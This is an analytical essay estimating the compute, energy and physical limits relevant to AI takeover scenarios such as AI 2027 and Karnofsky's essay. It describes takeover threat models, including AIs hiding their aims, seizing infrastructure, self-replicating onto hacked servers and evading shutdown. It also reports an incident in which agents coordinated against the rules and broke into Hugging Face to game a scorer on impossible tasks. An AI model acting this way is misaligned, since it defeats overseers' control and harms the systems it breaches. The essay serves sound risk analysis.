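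One candidate is a tiny whirl of current that can sit at either of two nearby spots in a superconducting film. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) moved such a whirl back and forth at 4.2 kelvin, giving off as little as four times the Landauer limit per cycle. Their apparatus could not carry out an erasure, so they used numerical analysis to estimate that one would give off less than ten times the limit. The refrigerator needed to keep the film that cold in a 300-kelvin room would multiply the heat by at least 70.

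### Computing without erasing

Landauer considered a computer that never erased anything, but gave up on the idea because the computer would have to record every step and its memory would soon fill. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts how Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. Bennett's computer runs the calculation forwards and keeps the record. It copies the answer into blank memory, then runs the calculation backwards, which undoes the record step by step. This leaves only the input and the answer, without erasing anything.

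A reversible machine could train an AI model while erasing far fewer bits. If training takes 10^26 FLOP and the chips erase ten bits per FLOP, they erase 10^27 bits. A finished model of a trillion 16-bit numbers occupies only 1.6 × 10^13 bits. A reversible machine would need blank memory to store the model, plus working space that it could restore to blank afterward.

Running backwards doubles the time, however, and the record can be far larger than anything else in memory. In 1989 Bennett showed how to shrink the record by running for longer. Suppose a calculation has 1,024 stages. The simple method stores a snapshot after each stage and runs 2,047 stages, counting those it runs backwards. The machine can instead run to the halfway point, keep only that snapshot, continue to the end, and then run the first half in reverse to clear the halfway snapshot. If it splits each half in the same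 way, and so on down to single stages, it never holds more than 11 snapshots, but it runs 59,049 stages, about 29 times as many as the simple method.

Computing faster produces more heat, even when nothing is erased. In the control experiment by Jun and colleagues, quick cycles gave off heat that slow ones did not. Changing the voltage on a wire warms it, and a faster change warms it more. Hannah Earley worked out the relation between speed and heat for reversible computers in 2022. If the heat per step is proportional to the speed, ten chips each running at a tenth of the speed do the same work as one chip at full speed and give off a tenth of the heat in total.

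The owner has to buy ten times as many chips, and the work has to split into parts that can run side by side. Much of AI computing can be split this way, but a long chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the last would take ten times as long. Reversible computing is therefore better for increasing the total amount of computation than for speeding up any one chain of reasoning.

Small demonstrations support the theory. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment that moved electric charge through a resistor without losing any information and gave off much less heat than kT ln 2. According to Markov, by 2014 superconducting circuits at 4 kelvin had also computed reversibly while giving off less heat than the limit, but they apparently could not be scaled up to a useful size. He doubted that reversible logic would save much energy in ordinary chips,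 which lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in the wires and the amplifiers along them.

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built reversible silicon chips in the 1990s, but these saved no energy in practice. One of them, Michael Frank, now works with Earley at Vaire Computing, a London company. In August 2025 Vaire tested a chip named Ice River, whose voltages rise and fall gradually, like a pendulum, so that it can reuse part of the energy in the next step. It used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Its deliberately simple logic included adders and shift registers, which pass bits along a line, according to Earley in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy*.

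FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones, and says Vaire hopes to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. Using 30 per cent less energy gives about 1.4 times as much computing per joule, so almost all of the estimated gain is still theoretical. An outside engineer told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, and another said the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

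### Learning with a finite memory

Bennett's method needs blank memory for every answer the machine keeps. A machine that goes on learning will eventually run out, and then it can store something new only by overwriting something old. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, use this to derive a limit on how much a system can learn per joule.

They count what a learner has learned as the number of bits by which its memory newly reduces uncertainty about its environment. If the environment can be in any of eight equally likely conditions and the learner finds out which, it has learned three bits. The derivation starts from an existing result about learning and heat. When a memory takes in data at temperature T, the information it gains about the data is at most (ΔS + Q/T)/(k ln 2), where ΔS is the change in the memory's own entropy and Q is the heat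 given off. The learner knows its environment only through the data, so it cannot learn more about the environment than about the data. The number of bits it learns, ΔI, therefore obeys the same limit:

ΔI ≤ (ΔS + Q/T)/(k ln 2).

A finite memory in constant use cannot keep gaining or losing entropy, so ΔS averages zero over many rounds of learning and overwriting. This leaves ΔI ≤ Q/(kT ln 2), or at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits learned per joule of heat at 300 kelvin. The limit is the same as for erasure because, in the long run, each new bit has to displace an old one.

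The limit fails if somebody supplies blank memory from outside and the heat given off in blanking it isn't counted. Takahashi and Hayashi show this with a simple copying procedure. For each bit of data, the learner flips a blank bit if the data bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the data bit is 0. Repeating this would restore the blank bit, so the procedure is reversible and, if run slowly enough, can give off arbitrarily little heat. The learner can therefore learn any number of bits using almost no energy. The heat was given off earlier and elsewhere, when someone set the memory to zeros. This could be a real exception for a single data centre that takes delivery of new memory chips. But for a whole civilisation, or an AI system that makes its own hardware, the factory is part of the system, so the limit applies again.

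Quantum computers also have to give off some heat. Their gates are reversible, so the middle of a calculation need not erase anything, and for some problems, such as factoring large numbers, they need far fewer steps than ordinary computers. But their qubits have to start in a known state, and the measurement that reads out the answer is irreversible. Resetting used qubits for the next calculation erases whatever they held, which gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat per bit. Correcting errors requires more of these resets during the calculation.

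Present AI systems are far below the learning limit. Takahashi and Hayashi compare two public language models, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B, and find that the larger one gained about 0.1 bits for each extra joule of training. They measure the gain by how much better the larger model compresses a billion tokens (fragments of words), so a test text twice as long would double the answer. The larger model's size gives a firmer comparison. Its roughly one billion parameters, at 16 bits each, cannot hold more than 1.6 × 10^10 bits. Takahashi and Hayashi estimate that training took about 7.3 × 10^9 joules, so the model learned at most about two bits per joule, which is twenty orders of magnitude below the limit.

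A limit on learning also does not translate directly into a limit on ability. Djordjevic (2026) points out in *Intelligence as Useful Structure* that a trained system that has stopped learning gains zero bits per joule but may still be highly capable. The paper also gives an example in which a learner that memorises a useful rule gives off as much heat as one that memorises irrelevant noise. The learning limit would not constrain an AI that carried out a plan after finishing its training. The AI would still erase bits whenever it ran, and the relevant measure for that is FLOP per joule.

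### From erased bits to FLOP

At Forethought's figure of ten erased bits for each 8-bit FLOP, the Landauer limit allows 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, which Forethought rounds down to 3 × 10^19. Ten erased bits is close to the minimum, though. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, and if every gate erased a bit, the maximum FLOP per joule would be 10 to 100 times lower.

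Whether Forethought's 10^13 FLOP per joule is right for today's hardware depends on the numerical precision of the operations. The table's figures for Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the B200, assume that each chip runs at its full rated speed and power.

| Chip and precision | FLOP/s | Watts | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^15 | 700 | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| H100, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 700 | 2.8 × 10^12 |
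| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 1,000 | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| B200, 4-bit | 9 × 10^15 | 1,000 | 9 × 10^12 |

Forethought's figure is about right for the B200 with 4-bit numbers, but two to four times too high for these chips with the 8-bit numbers that Forethought's ceiling assumes. Whole systems are less efficient, because servers also power fans, memory and networks, and chips rarely run at full speed. Takahashi and Hayashi assume only 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule for the training runs in their example. The gap to the Landauer limit is therefore closer to seven orders of magnitude than to Forethought's six and a half. This difference is too small to affect any conclusion about the far future.

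The individual switches on a chip account for less than half of this gap, counted in orders of magnitude. Jun and colleagues put the lowest switching energies of 2014 at around 1,000 kT, about three orders of magnitude above the limit. Most of the rest arises because a FLOP takes many switches and chips spend a lot of energy moving data.

Forethought also cites an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, that present chip technology has room for about a 200-fold improvement. That would raise efficiency from 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, still about 15,000 times below the ceiling set by the Landauer limit.

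### All the sunlight that reaches Earth

About 1,360 watts of sunlight fall on each square metre that faces the Sun at Earth's distance. Earth blocks a disc of 1.28 × 10^14 square metres, so it intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. A machine that used all of this power to compute at 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per joule would perform about 6 × 10^36 FLOP/s, as much as six billion trillion H100s. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, the same sunlight would support 1.7 × 10^30 FLOP/s.

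The heat would have to go back into space. A sphere the size of Earth that radiates 1.7 × 10^17 watts evenly has a surface temperature of about 279 kelvin, or 6 °C, so calculating the limit at 300 kelvin was reasonable. The example omits losses in collecting the light, and it leaves no sunlight for plants, people or the weather.

Lloyd's ultimate laptop performs 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second with one kilogram of matter. The sunlit planet erases about 6 × 10^37 bits per second, thirteen orders of magnitude fewer. The numbers differ because Lloyd counted energy that the machine keeps and reuses, whereas erasing 3.5 × 10^20 bits turns a joule of energy into heat, and the machine needs a new joule to continue. Lloyd's laptop avoids this loss only by limiting erasure to correcting its errors.

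The same difference affects Lloyd's lower figure of 10^40 operations per second for a kilogram of ordinary matter. If every operation erased a bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 2.9 × 10^19 watts, about 170 times the sunlight that Earth intercepts. With cooling for a thousand watts, about what one B200 needs, it could erase 3.5 × 10^23 bits per second, enough for the work of about 35 million H100s. To reach 10^40 operations per second with that cooling, it could erase a bit in at most about one operation in 3 × 10^16, and the other operations together would have to give off almost no heat.

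## How much compute, energy and speed do takeover scenarios need?

Few takeover scenarios include enough numbers to work out what hardware they would need. The most detailed is AI 2027, a month-by-month story that a small group of forecasters published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to do AI research. The systems improve very quickly during 2027, and in one of the story's two endings they take over. Dean (2025) estimated the computing power behind the story in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the leading AI company to be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person, on 6 per cent of the company's computing capacity. A copy is one running instance of the trained model, with its own task and train of thought.

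Dean equates fifty times human speed with 500 words per second, which assumes that a person thinks at about ten words per second. That figure is only a convention, since people speak at two or three words per second and a lot of human thinking isn't in words. A copy that produces words 50 times as fast will finish 50 times sooner only if it needs about as many words as a person to think something through.

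In his detailed figures for the last quarter of 2027, 600,000 copies each produce 430 tokens per second. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so each copy produces about 320 words per second, or about 30 times human speed. His headline implies about two and a half times as much total output. The detailed figures are easier to check because he also gives the model's size and the number of chips.

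### From one token to a power bill

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To produce one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP. Many models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so Dean describes each model by the size of one that uses all its parameters and needs the same compute. By this measure, his late-2027 model has two trillion parameters and needs 4 × 10^12 FLOP per token.

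At 430 tokens per second, one copy needs 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and 600,000 copies need about 10^21 FLOP/s. Dean gives them a million H100-equivalents, or about 1.7 per copy. He expects a data centre in 2027 to draw 550 watts per H100-equivalent, so each copy would use about 920 watts, less than half the power of an electric kettle. All 600,000 together would use 550 megawatts.

The table compares this with his figures for the start of 2027, when the model is larger and the copies are slower. He states the numbers of parameters, copies and chips, and the speeds, and the other rows follow from these. The last row uses an H100's rated 8-bit speed of 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

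| | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP per token | 2 × 10^13 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Tokens per second, per copy | 230 | 430 |
| FLOP/s per copy | 4.6 × 10^15 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| Copies | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| FLOP/s for all copies | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.0 × 10^21 |
| H100-equivalents | 400,000 | 1 million |
| Share of the chips' top 8-bit speed | 170% | 52% |

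With 8-bit numbers, the early figures would require chips to run at 170 per cent of their top speed, which is impossible. They would just about work with 4-bit numbers, which some newer chips can process twice as fast. The late figures are feasible with 8-bit numbers, though 52 per cent of top speed is high for chips that spend much of their time waiting for data.

Dean missed the problem because he started from the chip's memory rather than its arithmetic. A chip producing text has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token, which usually takes longer than the calculation. He imagines a large chip that an AI company might design for itself by 2027, with 17.8 terabytes of memory that it can read at 720 terabytes per second. A model of ten trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, fills five terabytes. Each copy also needs a cache, a working record of the text it has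 processed so far, which takes about 25 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens. Dean sets aside 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 copies that share one stored model.

The chip reads the model and all the caches, 16 terabytes in total, to generate one token for every copy, and it can do this 45 times per second. A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each, only about three times human speed.

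The company can run fewer copies to make each one faster. Suppose ten chips share the model and serve only ten copies. Each round of tokens requires reading about 5.3 terabytes, which the ten chips can do about 1,350 times per second. Each copy then thinks about 100 times as fast as a person, but the thousand chips run only 1,000 copies. Total output falls by a factor of about 15, because each reading of the model serves ten copies instead of 440. A scenario with very many copies may therefore need as many chips as one with very fast copies, but a scenario with both needs many more.

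### How far the figures could be wrong

The number of chips needed depends most on the size of the model. Dean expects the best model to shrink from ten trillion parameters to two trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human's. He attributes this to an extreme burst of algorithmic progress that the AI systems themselves would produce. If the model stayed at ten trillion parameters, running the same number of copies at the same speed would take five times as much computation.

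The other doubtful assumption is how busy the chips are. For OpenAI's public services in 2024, Dean assumed that chips did useful work at 10 per cent of their top speed. At that rate, the 600,000 copies would need about five million H100-equivalents, or 26 million with the larger model. He warns that his forecast of how the company uses its chips depends far more on the story's rapid progress than his forecast of how many chips exist does.

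OpenBrain also uses only a small part of its computing power to run the AI researchers. In late 2027 it has an average of 15 million H100-equivalents. It uses 35 per cent of them for research experiments, 22 per cent for generating training data, 20 per cent for training, 13 per cent for customers and 6 per cent for the AI researchers. Dean keeps the researchers' share at that level because running more of them would leave less computing for their experiments, and he expects them to have more ideas than they can test. He puts the leading company's power use at about ten gigawatts by December 2027, or 0.8 per cent of American generating capacity.

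The takeover in AI 2027 comes after this research, so it requires closer to 15 million H100-equivalents than one million. One million would be enough only if the AI systems were already as capable as they become in the story. Doubts about whether the research could go so fast are therefore best directed at how much the experiments can achieve. The electricity for the million copies is a minor part of the story.

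### Several hundred million workers at human speed

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes human-level AI systems that are no faster than people and would have to outnumber them to win. He assumes that the first such system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The compute used to train it could therefore run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for one year.

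Karnofsky notes that this is more than a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Both inputs come from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimated the computing needed for transformative AI partly by comparison with the brain. Karnofsky used values consistent with transformative AI arriving early, around 2036, and notes that the report's central estimates would give more copies.

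He gives a figure for FLOP but not for chips or power. Spread over a year, 10^30 FLOP is 3.2 × 10^22 per second. That would take 32 million H100s running at their full 16-bit speed, or about 80 million at 40 per cent of full speed, a common assumption for training. Epoch AI's estimates for Colossus 2 in Memphis, the newest very large data centre, imply that one H100-equivalent there draws about 845 watts before cooling. At that rate, the whole workforce would need between 27 and 67 gigawatts before cooling.

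Karnofsky's copies and Dean's need similar amounts of compute once speed is taken into account. A late-2027 copy in AI 2027 uses 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP/s to think about 30 times as fast as a person, so thinking at human speed would take roughly 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about half of Karnofsky's figure. Both estimates rely partly on guesses about how much computing a brain does, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

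They differ much more about training. Dean's training runs for the AI at the centre of the late-2027 story add up to about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, 25 times less than Karnofsky's 10^30. If human-level AI needed only that much compute to train and still needed 10^14 FLOP/s to run, the training hardware could run 13 million copies for a year. That is still a large workforce, but it is about the population of a big city and no longer comparable with the whole human race. If such AI needs less training compute, it will arrive sooner, but its first population will be smaller.

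### Starting from a few copies

The Cold Takes essay also describes a scenario in which people are cautious and run very few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks this might be even more dangerous, because most of the world's computers would be free for any AI that got loose. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase for this situation, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system might break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human helpers, earn money and rent more machines.

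The amount of computing needed at the start would be tiny, though the first copy would need more than the average of 1.7 chips per copy. A model of two trillion parameters at eight bits each takes up two terabytes, and an H100 holds about 90 gigabytes, so storing the model takes 23 chips even for a single copy. At Dean's price of $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server, they would cost a little under a million dollars. They would draw about as much power as ten kettles. Many companies and universities own that much equipment. Further copies would need few extra chips, since they share the stored model.

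In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI called U3 uses its developer's computers and never has to find its own. U3 develops through repeated self-improvement, automates the company's research, and hides its aims while the company and its rivals race ahead. It then secretly gains control of the company's infrastructure. It can use whatever computing power the company owns, and the company keeps buying more because U3 seems so useful. A chip shortage would slow U3 only as much as it slowed the company.

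### What exists in late 2026

AI computing capacity has grown about as fast as AI 2027 predicted. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to the autumn. At that rate, the total would reach about 36 million in early December 2026, compared with the 40 million Dean predicted for the end of the year.

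These totals are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* states that most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 either way. It counts chips when they are delivered, possibly some time before anyone switches them on. It compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, while Dean multiplied speed by the number of bits, but the two methods usually give similar answers.

Dean was less accurate about electricity, expecting AI data centres to need 29 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the 15 million H100-equivalents of January required over ten gigawatts, counting only the rated power of the chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for networks, cooling and other equipment, which brings the total to 25 gigawatts. If the 21 million H100-equivalents added since then draw as much power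 each as those in Colossus 2, the total is now about 43 gigawatts, compared with about 31 gigawatts for the state of New York at its peak.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity of any known AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents there in August, and a more recent estimate is just under 1.5 million, with 1,246 megawatts of power for the computers. The record for a single site was about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, and has doubled roughly every seven months.

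The next table sets the scenarios beside this supply. An asterisk marks a number that follows from the authors' figures by calculation.

| | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027: 600,000 copies at 30 times human speed | 1 million | 0.55 GW* |
| AI 2027: the whole company, late 2027 | 15 million | about 10 GW |
| Karnofsky: 300 million copies at human speed | 32 to 80 million* | 27 to 67 GW* |
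| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.5 million | 1.2 GW |
| All AI computing, December 2026 | about 36 million* | about 43 GW* |

One existing data centre has more computing capacity than Dean's 600,000 copies need. Enough power is available too, even if his figure of 550 watts per H100-equivalent is too low. At Colossus 2's rate, a million H100-equivalents would draw 845 megawatts before cooling. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

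The fit is a little worse than the table suggests, because of the time chips spend reading memory. Relative to their calculating speed, the 2027 chips Dean imagines read memory twice as fast as an H100. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's B200 and B300. A B200 both reads memory and calculates about 2.2 times as fast as an H100, so it lacks this advantage. Measured by memory speed, the 600,000 copies would need about two million H100-equivalents of present chips, around 40 per cent more than Colossus 2 has. Chipmakers are closing this gap quickly. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than its raw calculating speed.

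Two million H100-equivalents is also what Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as about 800,000 Google-designed chips. If both of the pessimistic corrections to AI 2027 are right, the copies would need 26 million, or almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing. Karnofsky's workforce would need either nearly all of it or more than twice as much as exists. All of these scenarios need less computing than the present supply or up to roughly twice as much, which is far below the physical limits.

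### Who holds the chips

A takeover by one company's AI systems depends on that company's share of the world's chips. Dean expected the leading company's share to rise from 5 per cent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 per cent at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the total. Google DeepMind had between one and 2.5 million, and OpenAI may have had slightly more. Most AI chips were therefore used for other purposes, such as running recommendation systems or serving other companies' customers.

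The leaders' share seems to be growing. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Dean's story had the leading company spending $30 billion in the whole year, so its budget was realistic, if anything low.

Some critics said the forecast paid too little attention to chips made in China. So far this has made little difference to the total. One of China's largest sites, which Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, according to a November report in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The lack of attention could matter more in a scenario where Chinese production catches up after 2027.

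### Seven hundred agents in one real intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Two of the three investigators work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research.

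The 1,200 agents probably ran on a tiny part of OpenAI's hardware. If each agent used 1.7 H100-equivalents, as in AI 2027, together they would have used about 2,000, roughly one seven-hundredth of Colossus 2. The real figure depends on the size and speed of the models, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to fill one large data centre.

Lack of contact between agents limited the number of attackers. Only a few per cent of the agents launched ever took part in the message board, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 active on it during the main stage of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several goals that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn something.

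This bears on why separate AI systems would coordinate, a question Karnofsky put off. Here they coordinated without instructions and against the rules, though not against humanity. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

The incident is a poor guide to how many agents a takeover would need. The agents ran on machines that OpenAI provided, and the attack faded partly because their runs ended. By the morning of 12 July, all the main coordinators that the investigators identified had stopped. An AI trying to take over would have to keep running while people tried to shut it down. The attackers also started with working login details exposed on the internet, and they broke into only one company. Multiplying 700 agents per company wouldn't give a reliable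 number for armies, governments and power grids, because these have different defences and many don't depend on a computer that an outsider can reach.

### What chips cannot supply

Like the intrusion, Karnofsky's scenario requires access more than computing. To survive attempts to unplug them, the AI systems in his Cold Takes essay need what he calls a headquarters, a property where they can safely run servers, do research and build robots or weapons. They might get one by recruiting allies, hiding on a company's machines or making a deal with a government. Each option takes persuasion, money and time without discovery, and more chips would help only indirectly.

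Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them with satellite images and building permits, and by September 2026 its database of 86 sites covered about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing, with about 13 per cent at the five largest sites. An AI population the size of the one in AI 2027 would need most of one such site or a share of several, so people could switch off the right buildings if they knew the AI systems were hostile and still controlled the switches. Two dozen chips in a rented server room would be far harder to find. This favours scenarios in which the AI starts small, but it would then need time to earn enough to run a larger population.

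Physical industry may be the scarcest input for AI systems trying to do without people. Dean found that the supply of AI chips depends mainly on advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and on production of the fast memory itself. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 per cent of the packaging, and SK Hynix of South Korea makes about 60 per cent of the memory. He also assumes that a chip stays usable for about four years. AI systems could seize existing chips, but if they killed or imprisoned the people who make new ones, they would have only a few years to learn to run the factories, mines and power stations themselves.

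## Do the ultimate limits bind on any of these scenarios?

By December 2027, the company in AI 2027 has 15 to 20 million H100-equivalents. At the upper figure, its chips perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s, and Dean expects them to draw about ten gigawatts. The real world already had nearly twice as much AI computing in December 2026, so this is a realistic fleet size to compare with the limits of physics.

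### One fleet and two limits

If each FLOP erases ten bits, which is Forethought's figure for 8-bit arithmetic, the fleet erases 2 × 10^23 bits per second. The Landauer limit at room temperature is 2.87 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit, so the whole fleet must give off at least 570 watts, which is less than the 700 watts a single H100 uses. The fleet in the story gives off about 17 million times the minimum.

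To apply the Margolus–Levitin theorem, we need the number of elementary operations in a FLOP, which has no standard value. Ten thousand is a reasonable guess, because an 8-bit multiplier contains several hundred logic gates, more precise arithmetic takes more, and the chip also has to move the numbers around. On that assumption, the fleet performs 2 × 10^26 elementary operations per second. Multiplying by h/4 gives the minimum energy that must take part in the computation, about 3 × 10^-8 joules, which is roughly the rest energy (mc²) of one uranium atom. Unlike the heat, this energy could in principle be reused.

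Both assumptions could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If each FLOP erased 10,000 bits instead of ten, the minimum heat would rise to 570 kilowatts. If the scenario also needed a thousand times as many FLOP, a millionfold error in total, it would rise to 570 megawatts, less than half of what the computers at Colossus 2 already draw. The other limit is looser still. A trillionfold error would raise the energy from 3 × 10^-8 joules to about 33,000 joules, the energy in two grams of sugar.

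A fleet a thousand times larger would still be out of reach in practice. At the efficiency Dean expects for 2027, it would draw ten terawatts, about half of humanity's energy use. Inefficient chips and a shortage of power stations would constrain the fleet many orders of magnitude before the Landauer limit did.

### The scenarios side by side

The table compares the scenarios and the present supply with three ceilings. The first is the most that machines running at the Landauer limit could do with 43 gigawatts, roughly what the world's AI computing draws now. The second is the most they could do with all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The third is the Margolus–Levitin limit for one kilogram of matter that uses all its mass-energy (mc²) for computing. The gaps are in orders of magnitude, rounded to the nearest whole number.

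| | FLOP/s | Gap to Landauer ceiling, 43 GW | Gap to Landauer ceiling, all sunlight | Gap to Margolus–Levitin ceiling, 1 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 chips, enough to hold one copy | 2.3 × 10^16 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
| AI 2027: 600,000 copies | 1.0 × 10^21 | 9 | 16 | 26 |
| AI 2027: the whole company | 2 × 10^22 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| Karnofsky: 300 million copies | 3.2 × 10^22 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| All AI computing, December 2026 | 3.6 × 10^22 | 8 | 14 | 24 |
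| Eight billion minds, a million times human speed | 8 × 10^29 | under 1 | 7 | 17 |
| *The ceiling itself, in FLOP/s* | | *1.5 × 10^30* | *6 × 10^36* | *5 × 10^46* |

The table's figure for present supply, 36 million H100-equivalents, is rough. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that in July Epoch AI counted more than 60 large sites with about 12 million H100-equivalents between them, or 27 per cent of the deployed total. That implies 44 million worldwide, though some of those sites were still under construction, which would make 44 million too high. The two estimates differ by less than a tenth of an order of magnitude.

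The scenario with eight billion minds is based on Yudkowsky, who asked readers of *Time* to picture a hostile superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds". He gave no population, so the table uses an assumed population equal to humanity's, and Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP/s for each mind at human speed. At the Landauer limit, this civilisation would need only 23 gigawatts. With the world's present chips, it would need more than five times the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule, the best efficiency that Forethought thinks present chip technology could reach, it would still need about twenty times humanity's energy use.

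So the most extreme hostile AI described in this debate is far beyond present engineering but within the Landauer limit. The calculation covers only operations and heat, not whether signals could cross a machine quickly enough for a single mind to think a million times as fast as a person.

### Loose limits and tight limits

Markov calls a limit "tight" if it obstructs long-term improvement of something engineers care about. He finds that energy limits derived from first principles are loose, and that "reasonably tight limits are rare".

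About twenty years ago, processor speeds fell short of the chip industry's plans because practical cooling systems could remove only so much heat from a few square centimetres of silicon. The industry's roadmap had predicted processors running at ten billion cycles per second by the 45-nanometre generation, but actual processors reached three or four billion. In 2004 Intel abruptly cancelled a processor meant to run at four billion because it used so much power in a small area that it needed awkward cooling. These chips gave off vastly more heat than the Landauer limit requires, so that limit was not what held them back. Manufacturers then put several slower processors on each chip, which increased total computing without making any one processor faster.

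Markov does find one fundamental limit that is fairly tight. In 1988 David Fisher worked out how much time a calculation can save by running on many processors. In t time steps, a signal can travel only a distance proportional to t, so the processors close enough to contribute to the answer fill a volume proportional to t³. Each of them can take at most t steps, so their combined number of steps is at most proportional to t⁴. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs a time proportional to at least the fourth root of T, however many processors there are. If the processors lie on a flat surface, the limit is the cube root.

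Ignoring constants, which Fisher's method cannot supply, a calculation of 10^12 operations would take at least 1,000 steps in three dimensions and 10,000 on a flat chip. Adding processors would not lower these minimums. Most takeover scenarios avoid the limit because they involve many separate AI workers, each running its own calculation. Markov makes a similar exception for web search, where a company can answer millions of separate queries in parallel. The limit matters more for a single mind that has to reach one answer very quickly.

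### How many chips make a black hole?

A large enough pile of anything collapses under its own gravity. The radius of a pile of servers grows with the cube root of the number of servers, but the radius of a black hole of the same mass grows in proportion to the number itself, so it eventually overtakes the pile's. Roberts calculates that the two radii are equal at roughly 10^37, which he gives first as a number of servers and then as a number of chips. With his figures of eight chips, 130 kilograms and 0.15 cubic metres per server, the pile would collapse at about 2 × 10^36 servers, or 2 × 10^37 chips.

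Such a pile would have the mass of 150 million Suns and, if centred on the Sun, would extend nearly twice as far out as Mars. Heat would destroy it long before gravity did. If each server used ten kilowatts, the pile's surface would have to be hotter than 600,000 kelvin to radiate the energy away. Even servers with the total mass of the Earth would give off more heat than the Sun does.

Roberts uses the black hole mainly to show that "there's no such thing as unbounded computation". He points out that the cycle in the classic story of an intelligence explosion, where AI systems design successively better AI systems, has to stop somewhere. He then asks whether this limit matters in practice, and answers "likely no" for someone who thinks of AI as a new technology, even an incredibly transformative one, but "likely yes" for someone who imagines it as an infinitely powerful god. He hopes that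 physics can rule out the most extreme outcomes and leave people to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of AI as they would for other revolutionary technologies.

But Roberts's argument doesn't rule out any of the outcomes in the table. Karnofsky's workforce would need at most about 80 million H100s, which have some 29 orders of magnitude less computing power than the black hole. A person could accept Roberts's physics and still expect a takeover by an AI whose powers are far less than godlike.

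Spending would reach its limit long before computing reached its physical limits. When Roberts wrote, a computer that could train the best models cost about $100 million. He expected companies to be able to afford two or three more tenfold increases, and the whole world economy about five. He estimated that the United States could spend at most $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, though that total is spread across many companies and many separate machines.

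### Growth that becomes infinite

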